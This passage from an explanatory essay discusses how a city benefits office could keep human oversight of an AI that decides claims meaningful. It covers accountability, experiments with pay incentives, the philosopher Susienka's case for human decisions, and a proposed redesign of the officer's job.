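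Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. But overseers may also feel responsible without one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, yet many participants rated themselves as responsible straight afterwards. A company could exploit this by giving overseers choices that make no real difference. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and think they shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

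To have a real choice, the benefits officer would need the authority to reverse a refusal without asking her manager, and time to find out whether she should. She may use this authority badly. In Angelova and colleagues' study, most of the judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have done. The city should therefore follow up on overruled decisions and tell officers how they turned out.

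### Answering for the process

The city can't easily judge officers by their results, because it may never learn of most wrongful refusals. It could instead ask an officer how she reached a decision, including which documents she read and what she asked the claimant, since she controls these things but not the outcome.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the cockpit experiments, later found that participants made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. This supports accountability in general, but they tested accountability for results, so the case for focusing on process is less certain. Asking for written reasons could also produce paperwork that nobody reads, and an officer could have a language model write them. Discussing a few randomly chosen files with a colleague each month would be harder to fake.

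Some problems can't be seen by checking one file at a time. If the AI refuses people with foreign surnames more often, each refusal may still look reasonable. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight, in which some people check individual decisions while others look for patterns and make sure the organisation follows the law. This also makes it harder for an organisation to blame only the person who approved the last file.

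### Paying people to think

The city could also pay officers to use their own judgement. *When Thinking Pays Off* tested this with 180 Americans, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. An AI suggested an answer for each image and showed its confidence. Participants could accept the suggestion or work out the answer themselves, which took longer.

One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second group earned 3p per correct answer, plus a flat 3p bonus if they had worked it out themselves. A third group also earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 6p bonus only for images where the AI wasn't confident.

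| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Correct answers | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Flat bonus | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Targeted bonus | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly made people accept fewer suggestions, but the evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is much weaker. *When Thinking Pays Off* reports the one-point gain as statistically significant, but with only 60 people per group, a difference that small would not be statistically significant in an ordinary test. The gain was about seven points on images where people tend to do better than the AI.

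Some participants also exploited the flat bonus. When it was offered, people chose to work out the answer and then gave the same one as the AI 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without a bonus. Many may have agreed with the AI, but some said they did this just for the money.

The experiment's underlying model suggests how large a bonus should be. If someone's effort costs her λ, and she has a probability P of being right on her own, the bonus that exactly makes up for the effort is:

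bonus = λ / P

For example, if the effort is worth 3p to her and she would be right 60 percent of the time, the bonus should be 5p. A larger bonus would encourage her to ignore the AI even when it is more likely to be right. In a real office, an employer would struggle to measure either number.

### Could rewards and monitoring backfire?

Paying or monitoring officers could weaken the concern for claimants that good oversight depends on, just as employees produced less when an employer imposed a minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. *When Thinking Pays Off* can't show whether this would happen, because its participants identified blurry pictures, a task that involves no moral duty. Much of the research has a similar problem. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, all using paid online workers. They warn that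 money may become participants' main motive, rather than what is at stake in the decision.

The safest change is to remove rewards for careless work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny, such as the number of files approved, and not letting people oversee an AI if they benefit when its output is approved. If an officer's bonus depends on staying within budget, ending the bonus stops penalising her for acting on her concern for claimants, without making that concern something she is paid for.

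New rewards are more likely to help when overseers have little commitment to lose. In Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment, fines made selfish people more reliable and pro-social people less reliable. Bonuses may therefore help more at a bank checking its AI for bookkeeping errors than at a benefits office whose staff took the job to help others. Small payments for each error found seem particularly risky at the benefits office, because small incentives are more likely to backfire than large ones.

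Monitoring should do less damage if officers help to design it, understand how it protects claimants and see their own results first. This is an inference from research on fines and workplace control, and it needs testing. The city could introduce a bonus in randomly chosen offices and end it after six months, while continuing to plant errors in every office. If officers who had received the bonus caught fewer errors after it ended than those who never had it, the bonus would have done lasting harm.

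### Should some decisions stay human?

All these measures assume that the purpose of oversight is to prevent mistakes. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka argues that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if an AI would always reach the same conclusion as human experts.

Susienka's argument relies on recognition respect, the respect that people deserve just for being human moral agents. A judge who sends someone to prison should understand what this means for that person's life and take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. An AI can't do this, and an official who merely reports the AI's answer doesn't. Judges and doctors also have special duties to the people they make decisions about, which they fail to fulfil if they hand the decisions over.

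Susienka thinks that people who have to apply a harsh law to someone in front of them keep asking whether the law is right. If AI applies it instead, they may stop asking and feel less responsible for their society. She doubts that letting people override the AI would solve this, because they will feel pressure to accept its decisions and will be further removed from those affected.

Susienka also considers the obvious reply, that people are owed the better decision. If officers refuse 4 percent of valid claims and the AI refuses 1 percent, leaving the decisions to officers would deny 30 more people their money for every 1,000 valid claims. Someone who loses her home because of an officer's mistake may not be comforted that the officer took her seriously. Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others like them, but experienced officers rely on past cases too, and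 a language model can read the details of an individual's file.

The reply is strongest when the AI is much more accurate and people broadly agree on what counts as a mistake. It may be unclear which decision is better when the decision depends on mercy or on whether a rule is fair, and that is where Susienka's argument is strongest. She also proposes a right, so a claimant who wanted the AI to decide could presumably waive it. But the right is worth little if the human spends a minute on the file and clicks "approve".

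### Redesigning the officer's job

The benefits office could combine many of these measures without reducing the number of files it handles. Suppose that of the officer's forty files a day, the AI would approve 34 and refuse six. The city could reorganise her work like this:

1. The AI approves 28 claims on its own. The officer gets the six claims it would refuse and six that it would approve, chosen at random and shuffled together, so she can't guess its answer.
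2. The AI collects the documents for these twelve files but hides its recommendation. If this saves five minutes per file, she has 35 minutes for each and an hour left at the end of the day.
3. She phones anyone whose papers are incomplete or whom she expects to refuse, then records her decision and the main reason for it.
4. She sees the AI's recommendation and can change her mind. If they still disagree, a second officer looks at the file before anyone is refused.
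5. Twice a week, the recommendation she sees is deliberately wrong. She finds out before the letter goes out, and her manager sees only the results for the whole office.
6. She can reverse a refusal without permission and has no approval target or savings bonus. Managers have to put any new rule for the AI in writing.
7. Another team checks for patterns across all the decisions, including the 28 a day that no officer sees. Each month, officers hear how appeals ended and what happened to some of the people they refused.

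When the man from the hospital applies, the officer notices a gap in his papers and phones him. She learns why he missed the deadline, finds the rule that allows a late payment and approves the claim. She sees only afterwards that the AI would have refused it.

The main drawback is that nobody reviews most of the approvals. If 1 percent of them are wrong, the city pays someone who isn't entitled to the money about once every four working days. The city may accept this, because a wrongful payment usually does less harm than leaving someone unable to pay rent.

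The city should still test the new job before introducing it everywhere. It could start with half its offices, chosen at random, then have experienced officers from elsewhere review a sample of refusals from every office without knowing which system produced them. The main measure should be how many wrongful refusals reach claimants, not how often officers overrule the AI. After a year, the city could turn the AI off in every office for a month and see which officers still phone people.
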